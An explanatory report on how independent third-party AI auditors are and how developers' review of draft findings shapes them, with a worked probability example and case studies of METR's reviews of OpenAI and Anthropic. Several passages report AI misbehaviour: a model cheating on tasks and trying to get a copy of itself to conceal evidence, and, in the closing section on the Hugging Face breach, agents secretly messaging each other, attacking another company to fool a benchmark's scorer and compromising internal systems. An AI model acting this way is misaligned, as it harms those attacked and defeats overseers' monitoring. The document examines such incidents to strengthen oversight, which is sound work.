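# The independence of third-party AI auditors and the sharing of draft findings with developers

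## What independence means and what sharing a draft can change

In third-party AI auditing, people outside an AI company test its models or inspect its safety practices, then tell others what they found. The company is called the developer, and any outside body that does this work is an evaluator. An auditor is an evaluator that checks a company's claims or conduct against a stated standard and issues a conclusion. Evaluators include non-profit research groups, government institutes, accounting firms and security testers. Some are embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the developer for a period with access to internal systems and people.

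Developers also test their own models, and in some ways they are better placed to do it than outsiders. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, acknowledged in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that internal evaluations were more mature than outside ones and drew on material that outsiders often lack. But outside evaluations are in demand because, as NTIA also noted, firms may judge themselves more leniently than an outsider would, and their internal results often stay private.

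The developer usually sets the terms on which an outside auditor works. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier companies (those building the most capable models) as largely controlling what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results.

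Whether readers should believe a published evaluation depends a good deal on the evaluator's independence. An evaluator is independent if it is free from ties and pressures that could distort its methods, conclusions or publication, or that would lead a reasonable outsider to suspect such distortion. Whether to believe the evaluation also depends on draft sharing, which covers whether the developer sees some or all of the report before publication and what it is allowed to do in response.

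### First, second and third parties

The usual labels, first-party, second-party and third-party, come from the testing of ordinary products. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, sorts assessments by who performs them. In a first-party assessment, an organisation assesses itself or something it provides. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the thing assessed, as a buyer or a consumer group does. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

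An outside consultant who acts on the provider's behalf and under its control still counts as first-party in this scheme, even if the report carries the consultant's name.

AI researchers have also used the same terms differently. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a 2022 survey of people who audit algorithms by Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, classed internal teams as first-party auditors, contractors as second-party, and those with no contractual relationship to the target as third-party. Its example of a third-party audit is the news organisation ProPublica's analysis of a score that courts used to predict reoffending. ProPublica found that the score wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants.

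The choice of definition has caused disputes. Two researchers, working as contractors, audited the hiring-software company pymetrics by examining its code and testing it on deliberately biased data. They published their methods and results at an academic conference. Many members of that research community then signed an open letter objecting that pymetrics had marketed the study as a "third-party audit" even though it had funded the work and several of its employees were co-authors. Another hiring company, HireVue, drew criticism for misrepresenting its audit's results and for putting the report behind a non-disclosure agreement.

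By the no-contract test, very little scrutiny of frontier AI that uses non-public information is third-party. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for how such audits should work, that developers who share this information with outsiders typically do so under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. The ISO/IEC test of control seems more useful, though it is harder to apply. A contract can restrict what an evaluator says, but it can also guarantee access and the right to publish. An evaluator without one may be free of the developer's control but unable to see anything that matters.

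ISO/IEC also distinguishes independence, which it defines as freedom from another's control or authority, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. An evaluator who holds shares in a developer can be independent in this sense and still have a conflict of interest, which is a financial, personal or career tie that gives a reason to favour or harm the firm. The broader sense of independence used here covers both control and conflicts of interest.

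### Independence in fact and in appearance

Financial auditing also distinguishes independence in fact, which means the auditor's judgement is actually free, from independence in appearance, which means an informed outsider would think it is. AI evaluators have inherited this distinction.

The American rule for auditors of listed companies covers both an accountant's actual impartiality and how it appears to investors (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US securities markets, will not recognise an accountant as independent if the accountant is incapable of objective and impartial judgement, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude so. The SEC kept this general standard when it later revised its more detailed independence rules, according to CAQ (2021), a body for the American audit profession.

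It is not enough for an auditor to be independent in fact, mostly because nobody can see whether they are. In a speech on accountants' independence, Cook (1950) retold an exchange from a Senate hearing in which a senator asked the accountants' witness who audited him. "Our conscience," the witness replied. Cook thought this fairly summarized a large part of the idea, because he saw independence as a state of mind that an accountant can seldom demonstrate. An accountant may not even notice being influenced.

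Readers judge an auditor's independence by what they can observe, such as contracts, fees and shareholdings. In a release on its independence rules, the SEC reasoned that investors who do not believe an auditor is independent will draw little confidence from its opinion. Even an honest report does not serve its purpose if nobody trusts it. The *Code of Ethics* (2026) of ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, similarly refers to what a "reasonable and informed third party" would conclude.

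The appearance of independence is only a rough guide to actual independence. An evaluator may be scrupulous despite visible ties to a developer, and one with no visible ties may have learned to avoid findings that would get its access cut. But visible arrangements matter more to readers of frontier AI evaluations than to investors, because so much of the underlying evidence is confidential.

### Five sources of pressure

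Accountants have already catalogued most of the relevant pressures. For assurance work other than audits and reviews of accounts, the ICAEW code has separate sections on fees, actual or threatened litigation, recent service with a client, employment with a client and long association with a client. It has no section on control of access, a pressure to which AI evaluators seem more exposed.

Payment is the most obvious pressure on an auditor. Brundage and colleagues hold that a fee should never depend on the result, and that no single client should supply a material share of an audit firm's revenue. Other professions set that limit at 10 or 15 per cent of annual fees. An evaluator needs at least ten clients to keep each one to 10 per cent, which is difficult when so few companies build frontier models, and Brundage and colleagues concede that AI may need a higher threshold. Selling advice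 to the same client adds to the problem, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) treats the double role of auditor and consultant as a serious conflict of interest. Researchers have directly tested how much the source of the money changes what auditors report, using pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

An evaluator who takes no money from a developer still needs access to its model. Developers decide who gets access and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out, and researchers who probe a model uninvited risk losing what access they have. A developer can also withhold details of the model or, as Kalkar and colleagues report, allow too little time for the evaluator to reach a confident conclusion. Such limits can weaken a finding even when nobody has asked the evaluator to soften it. One remedy, which Brundage and colleagues borrow from financial auditing,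 is for the auditor to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without good reason.

A flat fee paid in advance removes any reward for a favourable result on the current engagement, but an auditor may still suspect that future work or continued access depends on one. This pressure can exist even if the developer says nothing, as long as it is free to choose another auditor next time. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, add that evaluators who work closely with a developer's staff may soften findings out of familiarity. They suggest rotating people between successive reviews, although each new person then has to learn systems that the previous one already understood.

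Staff also move between auditors and developers. An evaluator who hopes to work at the developer next year has a reason to be agreeable now, and one who came from there may be judging former colleagues or may hold shares in the company. Cooling-off periods, which bar such moves for a set time, are the standard answer, but the talent pool is small. Charnock and colleagues think that excluding everyone with past ties to a frontier developer would be impractical and undesirable, so they rely on disclosure. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company under audit, but would let recent employees do narrow technical work as subcontractors. They also note that former employees of a private company may find it hard to sell their shares at short notice.

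The last pressure on auditors is legal. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises a 2024 workshop at which the researcher Deb Raji listed the lack of protection against retaliation among the barriers AI auditors face. Harley Geiger, who coordinates a policy group for security researchers, explained that existing law makes room for software security testing but needs to explicitly cover tests for problems such as bias or harmful output. A contract can fill some of the gap with a safe harbour, the developer's promise not to sue over good-faith testing within the agreed scope. Charnock and colleagues note that without a safe harbour, evaluators have a reason to test less or to word their conclusions more gently.

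Legal risk can also come from third parties. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors could face liability far out of proportion to their fees and would rationally decline to audit the riskiest systems, which most need it. No check on the wording of reports would reveal this problem, because those audits would never happen.

### From no notice to a veto

All five pressures can act from the day an evaluator signs a contract, but a draft gives them something definite to act on. The possible arrangements run from nothing at all to a full veto:

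- No notice: the developer reads the report when everyone else does.
- Advance notice: the developer learns that a report is coming, and may see the finished text, but the evaluator does not invite comments.
- Factual check: the developer may point out errors and cannot require any change.
- Redaction right: the developer may have specified confidential material removed.
- Approval right: the developer may stop publication, or make it depend on changes to the text.

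Editorial control is the final say over a report's methods, conclusions, wording and release. The evaluator keeps full control if the developer may only check the draft for factual errors, but loses it if the developer has a right to approve the report. The effect of a redaction right depends on how the contract words it. Charnock and colleagues recommend a narrow right, under which the developer may remove sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and the evaluator tells readers whether the redactions affect its conclusions. A right to remove anything non-public comes close to an approval right, because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public.

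They also describe an "exit clause", under which the developer may block publication of the findings but the public still learns that the assessment took place, when, and for what purpose. They see why this might persuade a reluctant developer to take part, but they think developers should not be able to block publication.

An evaluator's independence depends on more than its contract. Even if the contract only requires it to let the developer check the draft for factual errors, an evaluator that badly wants to be invited back may accept changes it could refuse. An evaluator less worried about being invited back might refuse the same changes under an identical contract.

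### Why share a draft, and why not

The most obvious reason to share a draft is that evaluators make mistakes, because they examine unfamiliar systems, often in a hurry. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have set points in the process to correct factual errors, supply context the auditors missed and respond to preliminary conclusions. They also want companies' objections put on record, so that readers can see what the companies disputed and how the auditors answered.

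Sharing a draft can also help keep secrets and dangerous details out of the published report. Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data and internal tools are valuable, and trade-secret, privacy and export-control law may all limit what an evaluator can publish. Some details are dangerous no matter who has them. In biosecurity, even the test questions and answer keys may contain information that should not circulate widely. The developer often knows better than the evaluator which harmless-looking sentence reveals sensitive information.

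A developer may also need time to fix a flaw before attackers read about it. In software security, the long-standing custom is to tell whoever can fix a flaw before making it public, but customs in AI are less settled. At the workshop that Stanford HAI describes, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said that his own practice amounted to writing a paper and putting it online. When many other companies have built a flawed model into their products, it is unclear whom the finder should tell, and a draft sent only to the developer does not inform those companies.

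However, sharing a draft invites bargaining over its wording. "Failed" can become "showed room for improvement", and no single edit looks like censorship. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a near miss that revealed an important weakness. The auditor may face pressure to leave it out on the ground that no harm resulted, and every remaining sentence would still be true.

The factual check has a weakness because the developer is often the only party with access to the facts. If an evaluator writes that a monitoring system missed something and the developer replies that a different system caught it, the evaluator may be unable to verify the reply. One partial remedy is an attestation, a formal statement by the developer confirming a fact, which the evaluator may then publish. Readers can at least see that the claim relies on the developer's word, and the developer is on record if the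 statement turns out to be false.

Delay can also make findings out of date. Brundage and colleagues observe that changes to an AI system can make an accurate audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks, so after a month of negotiating redactions, the report may describe a version of the system that no longer exists. Setting a deadline for comments, after which the evaluator publishes regardless, solves most of this problem. It does not prevent outright suppression, though, and the only way to do that is to give the developer no right to approve the report.

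Finally, a developer that sees the draft early can prepare its public response. It can brief journalists or publish its own account just before the evaluator's. Some of this is fair, since readers benefit from an informed reply. But the press office can use the same days that engineers use to repair a flaw, and it is hard to see how a contract could allow the repairs while forbidding the publicity work.

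### A worked example

Some arithmetic helps to show where the damage falls. The numbers below are invented, and they measure no actual developer or evaluator.

Suppose a fifth of all models have a serious flaw, and auditors report unfavourably on 80 per cent of flawed models and, by mistake, on 10 per cent of sound ones. If they audit 1,000 models, 200 of them flawed, they will give favourable reports to 40 flawed models and 720 sound ones. A model with a favourable report therefore has a 5.3 per cent chance (40/760) of being flawed, well below the 20 per cent chance before the audit. Of the 240 unfavourable reports, 160, or 67 per cent, concern flawed models.

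If developers see the drafts and persuade the evaluators to soften half of the unfavourable reports into favourable ones, 80 flawed models and 40 sound ones gain favourable reports. Of the 880 favourable reports, 120 are then about flawed models, so the chance of a flaw behind a favourable report rises to 13.6 per cent. A reader who does not know about the softening will still think it is 5.3 per cent. If the evaluators soften every unfavourable report, the chance returns to 20 per cent and the reader learns nothing from the audits.

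| Arrangement | What the reader sees | Flawed | Sound | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All audited, no interference | Favourable report | 40 | 720 | 5.3% |
| All audited, no interference | Unfavourable report | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| All audited, half of unfavourable reports softened | Favourable report | 120 | 760 | 13.6% |
| Half audited, every unfavourable report blocked | Favourable report | 20 | 360 | 5.3% |
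| Half audited, every unfavourable report blocked | No report | 180 | 440 | 29% |

Softening findings also hurts developers who never interfere. When auditors do not appear independent, readers may suspect that some reports have been softened. Because they cannot tell which, they have to discount every favourable report, including the honest ones.

The calculation assumes that softening affects correct and mistaken findings equally often, but an honest factual check would change mistaken findings more often. Suppose the developers' comments turn half of the 80 mistaken unfavourable reports into favourable ones and leave the 160 correct unfavourable reports alone. The share of systems with a flaw then rises from 67 to 80 per cent among those with unfavourable reports, and falls from 5.3 to 5.0 per cent among those with favourable ones. Showing developers the draft can therefore make the published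 results better or worse, depending on which findings they get changed.

A veto, by contrast, leaves favourable reports as reliable as before but keeps unfavourable ones from readers. Suppose evaluators audit only half of the 1,000 models, chosen without regard to whether they are flawed, and developers block every unfavourable report. Of the models with favourable reports, 5.3 per cent have a flaw, the same share as without a veto. The models with no report are the 500 that nobody audited plus the 120 whose reports the developers blocked, and 180 of those 620, or 29 per cent, have a flaw. For each of the 120, the reader therefore sees a 29 per cent chance of a flaw, when the unfavourable report would have shown a 67 per cent chance.

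This assumes that an outsider cannot tell a blocked audit from one that never took place. An exit clause removes that uncertainty by requiring the developer to disclose that the assessment happened. If developers block only bad news, a known audit with no published findings then implies the same 67 per cent as the missing report. A developer would probably say that it had blocked the report to protect secrets, and sometimes that would be true, which would weaken the inference. Charnock and colleagues also warn that developers may be readier to commission one-off reviews when they expect favourable findings. In that case the starting rate among unaudited models would be worse than one in five, and a missing report should worry the reader more than these figures suggest.

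## METR's reports on OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 to 2026

METR is a nonprofit that studies AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It gets most of its funding from donations and takes no money from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. Its reports on OpenAI and Anthropic show how draft sharing works because METR often tells readers what power the developer had over the text.

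METR does not need a developer's permission to test models that anyone can download, such as the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists its 2025 tests of these models as having no company involvement, and those of OpenAI and Anthropic models as partnerships. METR could publish what it liked about the Chinese models, but it had no inside information about them. In a partnership, METR gets early access and confidential information, and the developer usually gets some say over what METR publishes. In a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR once described these partnerships as informal pilots that lacked the formal arrangements and access commitments it thought evaluators should have.

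### What OpenAI had to approve

METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, with a "note on independence" about OpenAI's review of the text. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, posted a list on the forum LessWrong of what METR had removed: details and exact wording of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI on 1 August. He wrote that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone.

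The checklist was a set of questions for OpenAI. METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that its test results were not misleading. The answers were attestations, and readers had to rely on METR's summary of them.

In October 2025 METR published a review of how OpenAI had tested gpt-oss-120b. Anyone would be able to retrain the model once OpenAI released its weights, so OpenAI's researchers first trained it to be dangerous in biology and cybersecurity to see how dangerous it could become. METR reviewed this method but did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its post to OpenAI for review and approval, and METR said the GPT-5 report had gone through a similar process.

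OpenAI had also required in advance that METR's recommendations improve the tests, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days with data OpenAI could obtain. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, but METR's own table adds up to eight, probably because METR counted one urgent item as only partly addressed.

That item asked OpenAI for clear criteria for when a model reaches "High" capability, one of the danger levels in its safety policy. OpenAI replied that it had fixed internal thresholds in advance for biological and chemical risks, but it did not share the thresholds or the reasoning behind them. METR published all of this. Its discussion of how OpenAI followed up on the recommendation had also referred to differences between OpenAI's published paper on the experiment and an earlier draft. METR removed that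 reference at the request of OpenAI, which considers the content of pre-release drafts confidential.

METR called this its one material edit and said that its conclusions and takeaways did not change. That may well be right, but the edit removed some of the support for METR's criticism on the only urgent recommendation that it thought OpenAI had not fully met. A comparison of drafts is good evidence of how a company responds to criticism. OpenAI's reason, as METR reports it, would also cover anything in a draft, not just trade secrets or dangerous details.

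METR's later notes are more explicit about who approves the text. METR needed approval from OpenAI's "comms and legal team" for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model it evaluated in November 2025, and again for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. In both cases it had an informal understanding that the team would check for confidential information and intellectual property rather than approve conclusions about safety or risk. METR said it had not changed any conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, or made any other changes it considered problematic. It was also free to publish whatever relied only on public information.

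However, OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR disclosed this in a footnote and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". In the terms used above, OpenAI held an approval right over part of the report and promised informally to use it only as a redaction right. A communications team is a less obvious choice than a legal team for checking confidentiality, since its usual job is to look after the company's public image.

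METR's risk judgement in the Codex-Max report relied on non-public information. METR forecast how capable OpenAI's agents might become over the following six months, and judged the risk to be low on the assumption that they would still fail at least half the time on tasks that take an expert more than 20 hours. METR's table of OpenAI's assurances lists only one thing in support of this assumption, which is that OpenAI shared confidential information about it. METR assumed that all the assurances were true and had not independently verified any of them.

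The approval step does not seem to have delayed that report for long, and the testing seems to have been more rushed than the review. On 12 November METR learned that a bug might have affected its results, and it collected its main results after that. It sent OpenAI a preliminary version on 14 November and published the report on 19 November.

OpenAI also allowed METR to publish some unflattering findings. METR reported that it had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tasks more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. It estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, or more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider either figure robust. It also mentioned incidents that OpenAI had disclosed to it, including the model's attempts to get another copy of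 itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

Still, METR concluded overall that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach "Critical", the danger level at issue in OpenAI's policy on AI self-improvement. METR did not say in any of these four reports that a model was too dangerous to release. Nobody outside OpenAI can know how its communications and legal team would treat a report that said so.

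### Redactions that METR could check

Anthropic and METR sent each other drafts. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acts on its own, against people's wishes, in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk from Anthropic's models of summer 2025 was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with a review by its own staff and another by METR.

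METR received a draft on 20 August 2025 that included the passages Anthropic planned to redact. As METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains, Anthropic asked it to comment publicly on four things:

- the nature and scope of the redactions;
- whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them;
- whether they struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency;
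- whether anything hidden was material to METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions fairly small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filtered data and trained its models, differences between model generations, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic had marked each redaction in the public text, and METR agreed that the details were either commercially sensitive or open to misuse.

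METR did recommend one improvement, which was for Anthropic to summarise the confidential figures it had used to rule out a dramatic jump in ability between two models. According to the final report, Anthropic had shared with METR an estimate of the growth in "effective compute", which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, and some details on how two versions of the model differed. METR said these were the only redactions that mattered to its assessment.

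Readers of a redacted report normally cannot tell whether the missing parts would change their minds. Here METR had read those parts and could tell readers what sort of information Anthropic had hidden and whether it mattered. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report*, a post on LessWrong, called the scheme a great way to publish risk reports without leaking sensitive information. However, METR could not directly verify the compute estimates, so it could not tell readers whether Anthropic's numbers were right.

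METR's questions also exposed a mistake. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for suspicious reasoning may learn to leave the suspicious parts out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. If METR had accepted Anthropic's first statement, both METR's report and Anthropic's would probably have repeated the error.

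To test the other attestations, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen their employer's answers. By publication it had interviewed only one volunteer, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. A single interview is a weak check, but most outside reviewers never get to speak with an employee who can contradict the company's answers.

The exchange improved Anthropic's report and made METR's review less critical. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor. A few of the remaining issues were new, so Anthropic addressed more than the totals suggest. The public knows that Anthropic's argument was originally weaker only because METR published the counts.

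Anthropic also reviewed METR's text before publication, as their nondisclosure agreement required. METR had an informal understanding with Anthropic, as it had with OpenAI, that this was a check for leaks. Anthropic made no changes and agreed to link to METR's review as written. METR may have been no freer formally than it was with OpenAI, but Anthropic also invited it to criticise Anthropic's redactions in public.

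When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it again read an unredacted text and discussed the redactions. Two months later it reviewed a section of another Anthropic report, which argued that the company's models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research and development. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), part of its evidence came from its earlier Opus 4.6 review, for which Anthropic had shown it five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions.

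This is the best evidence so far that a confidential relationship with a developer does not stop METR from publishing a finding the developer would dislike. However, METR objected to Anthropic's argument, and a badly supported claim that risk is low can still be true. A developer would find it harder to accept a published finding that the risk was high.

### A public report that no company could block

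METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR assessed whether the AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small ones but could not make them highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

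The process gave the companies control over confidential evidence and left the conclusions to METR:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, along with non-public information about what the models could do and how the company used and monitored them.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and could have information about itself redacted or made anonymous.
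4. METR wrote the public report, combining the approved information with its own tests and public sources.
5. A week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft for notice only. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.
6. METR published the report with a statement that, except where it noted otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

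The companies could therefore redact evidence and check and dispute facts in the public text, but they had no right to stop a report whose conclusions they disliked. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) added that the broad access had let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its previous projects had needed.

However, the separation was only partial, because a company could still weaken a conclusion by withholding a fact. METR told readers about redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it acknowledged was subjective. It also said the companies had removed, without notice to readers, some interesting details that supported its main claims.

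Until a company approved its first piece of non-public information for the report, it could also withdraw for any reason without the public being told. This is worse for readers than the exit clause that Charnock and colleagues described. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers of the Frontier Risk Report cannot tell whether a fifth began and dropped out after reading its private report.

METR also wrote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this affected both the project's design and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

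Leaving out a claim that one cannot defend is ordinary good practice. But METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, which seems a bigger loss. A customer, regulator or employee might well want to know which of the four companies monitors its agents least carefully, and that company would have a reason to improve if this were public.

METR did not keep these terms for its next evaluation of an OpenAI model. The GPT-5.6 Sol report, published about five weeks after the Frontier Risk Report, needed OpenAI's approval.

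### The companies' case for reviewing drafts

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that good testing sometimes requires access the public does not have, such as to models with fewer safeguards, raw reasoning and unpublished results. Assessors sign nondisclosure agreements so that OpenAI can share these things, and OpenAI then reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. OpenAI offers to pay all assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results.

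The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build frontier models, takes a similar view of access in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It recommends giving assessors only the information they need and protecting training data and model weights. It also warns that detailed documentation of a safeguard could help someone defeat it.

METR accepts that leaks are a real danger. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved may know which developer they are working with, and they discuss the model only by codename.

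But OpenAI's contracts give it more power than these reasons require. Under the excerpts OpenAI has published, an assessor may use its work for non-commercial research and publication only if the work reveals no confidential information and OpenAI approves it in writing beforehand. A paper containing no confidential information would still need approval, and the excerpts do not limit the grounds on which OpenAI may refuse. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so METR's terms may differ. METR says it can freely publish anything that relies only on public information.

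The definition of confidential information is also broad, covering the outputs of any model version that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date and any work the assessor produced by using one. An assessor who waits for the release can publish more freely, but only about results from the released version. METR also tested a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI never releases that version, a contract like this would keep the results confidential even after the launch.

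METR also understood the review's purpose more narrowly than OpenAI did, as a check for confidential information and intellectual property, while OpenAI's post adds factual accuracy. Correcting facts is useful, as the chain-of-thought episode at Anthropic showed, but a company with an approval right can insist on its version of a disputed fact.

In *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), OpenAI asks evaluators to disclose the claim they are testing, the tasks, the exact system, the budget, and their checks for cheating and other distortions. OpenAI cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4 as a good example, because METR cut its estimate of the model's abilities from about 13 hours to about 6 after finding that the model had cheated on some tasks. OpenAI made its list "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns." It did not say there who decides when those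 concerns outweigh disclosure, but its published contract terms give that decision to OpenAI.

The same post shows that a developer can influence a report well before there is a draft. OpenAI asks evaluators who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding tool, and it gave METR a setup guide for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has a fair reason for this, since a poor setup can make a model look less capable than it is. The advice would tend to raise the scores, making the model look both better as a product and more dangerous. The limits OpenAI set on the gpt-oss recommendations are harder to defend on those grounds, because they excluded any improvement that would have taken longer than 14 business days.

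### Is approval acceptable if the report is not oversight?

METR defends OpenAI's approval right on the grounds that these reports were never meant as formal oversight. It argues that developers will share secrets only if they can prevent leaks, and that the public gains something from a report based on those secrets even if it cannot fully rely on it. As long as METR is open about this limitation, it argues, nobody should rely on the report too much. METR also sees value in trying out methods for third-party evaluation without the friction of a formal oversight relationship.

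The warning may not reach the people who need it. OpenAI's November 2025 post described third-party assessments as an independent layer of evaluation that helps validate safety claims, and cited METR's GPT-5 report as an example of published work. Someone who learns of the report from that post has not read METR's note. Even METR's own post on GPT-5.6 Sol begins its summary by calling the work "an independent external evaluation", and a footnote explains the legal right to block conclusions.

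METR's assurance that it changed no conclusions because of the review also covers only changes made after it wrote a draft. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR held back some unflattering claims even though no company could veto the text, so it probably holds back at least as much when a company can.

There is also a selection problem, because readers see this assurance only in reports that OpenAI approved. If OpenAI blocked a conclusion, METR could still publish the parts based on public information, but it might not be free to explain what was missing, since OpenAI's published contract terms make the agreement confidential. OpenAI also had to approve the footnote disclosing its veto. It deserves credit for doing so, but readers depend on it to keep allowing that disclosure.

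The main problem with METR's argument is that it supports a narrower power than the one OpenAI had. To protect its secrets, a developer only needs to be able to remove them from the report, not block the conclusions. A conclusion might occasionally reveal a secret, for example by implying how much computing power a company plans to use. Even then, METR can state that confidential information bears on an assumption without revealing that information, as it did in the Codex-Max report.

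A better argument for METR is that it might have had no choice. If OpenAI had refused to share anything in 2025 without a right to approve the report, METR could have tested GPT-5 only after release, as it tested DeepSeek's models, with no answers to its checklist. A report that OpenAI could veto was probably more useful to the public than a test after release. METR accepted the same terms for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but the argument was weaker by then because OpenAI had just taken part in the Frontier Risk Report without a right to approve it.

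## The investigation of OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

According to a letter from a member of the US House (Office of Representative Casar, 2026), Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an outside party had broken into its systems. The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI had been running on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to leave each other messages. Some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. About 5 per cent of the agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model METR had reported on in June, and nearly all the others ran on an unreleased research model.

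These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR wrote with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. OpenAI gave the investigators access while its own staff were still working out what had happened. OpenAI had more to lose than in an ordinary evaluation, because its agents had already harmed another company.

### What the investigators could ask

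Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR. On METR's usual terms, they took no payment from OpenAI but had free use of its models. They estimate that they used about $400,000 worth in six days.

The main evidence was over a thousand transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and most were far too long for a person to read. The investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol read them, although that model had taken part in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had lied. Greenblatt later wrote that the output of these analysis agents was often wrong or overconfident, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI over copyright. Using another company's model would have meant sending that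 company OpenAI's raw transcripts, which OpenAI might well have refused to allow.

METR had published its own view of how outsiders should investigate such incidents on 28 July, according to METR's *Updates* page. The next day it agreed with OpenAI on a narrower inquiry, limited to seven questions. Six resembled questions in METR's post: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything and how they worked together. Three other topics from the post were left out:

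- whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how training had produced the behaviour.

The two sides also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to fix them.

OpenAI asked for the seventh question, whether ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was reasonable, and the investigators answered that it had. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the benchmark's target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. But the question OpenAI added could spread the blame to a benchmark, and the investigation did not include the question about OpenAI's own training.

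OpenAI also chose the period the investigation covered. It began on 26 June, when OpenAI said a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems, and ended on 13 July, when OpenAI said the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. The transcripts supported the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope. OpenAI had said publicly that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators could not look into either.

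In a letter to OpenAI, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited a New York Times report that the company had dictated the investigation's terms and allowed data on only one week. The formal period was 18 days, but virtually every transcript the investigators read dated from 7 July or later, so the one-week claim is close to the truth. Blumenthal added that researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts, and suggested that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also called the outside investigation incomplete and limited in scope.

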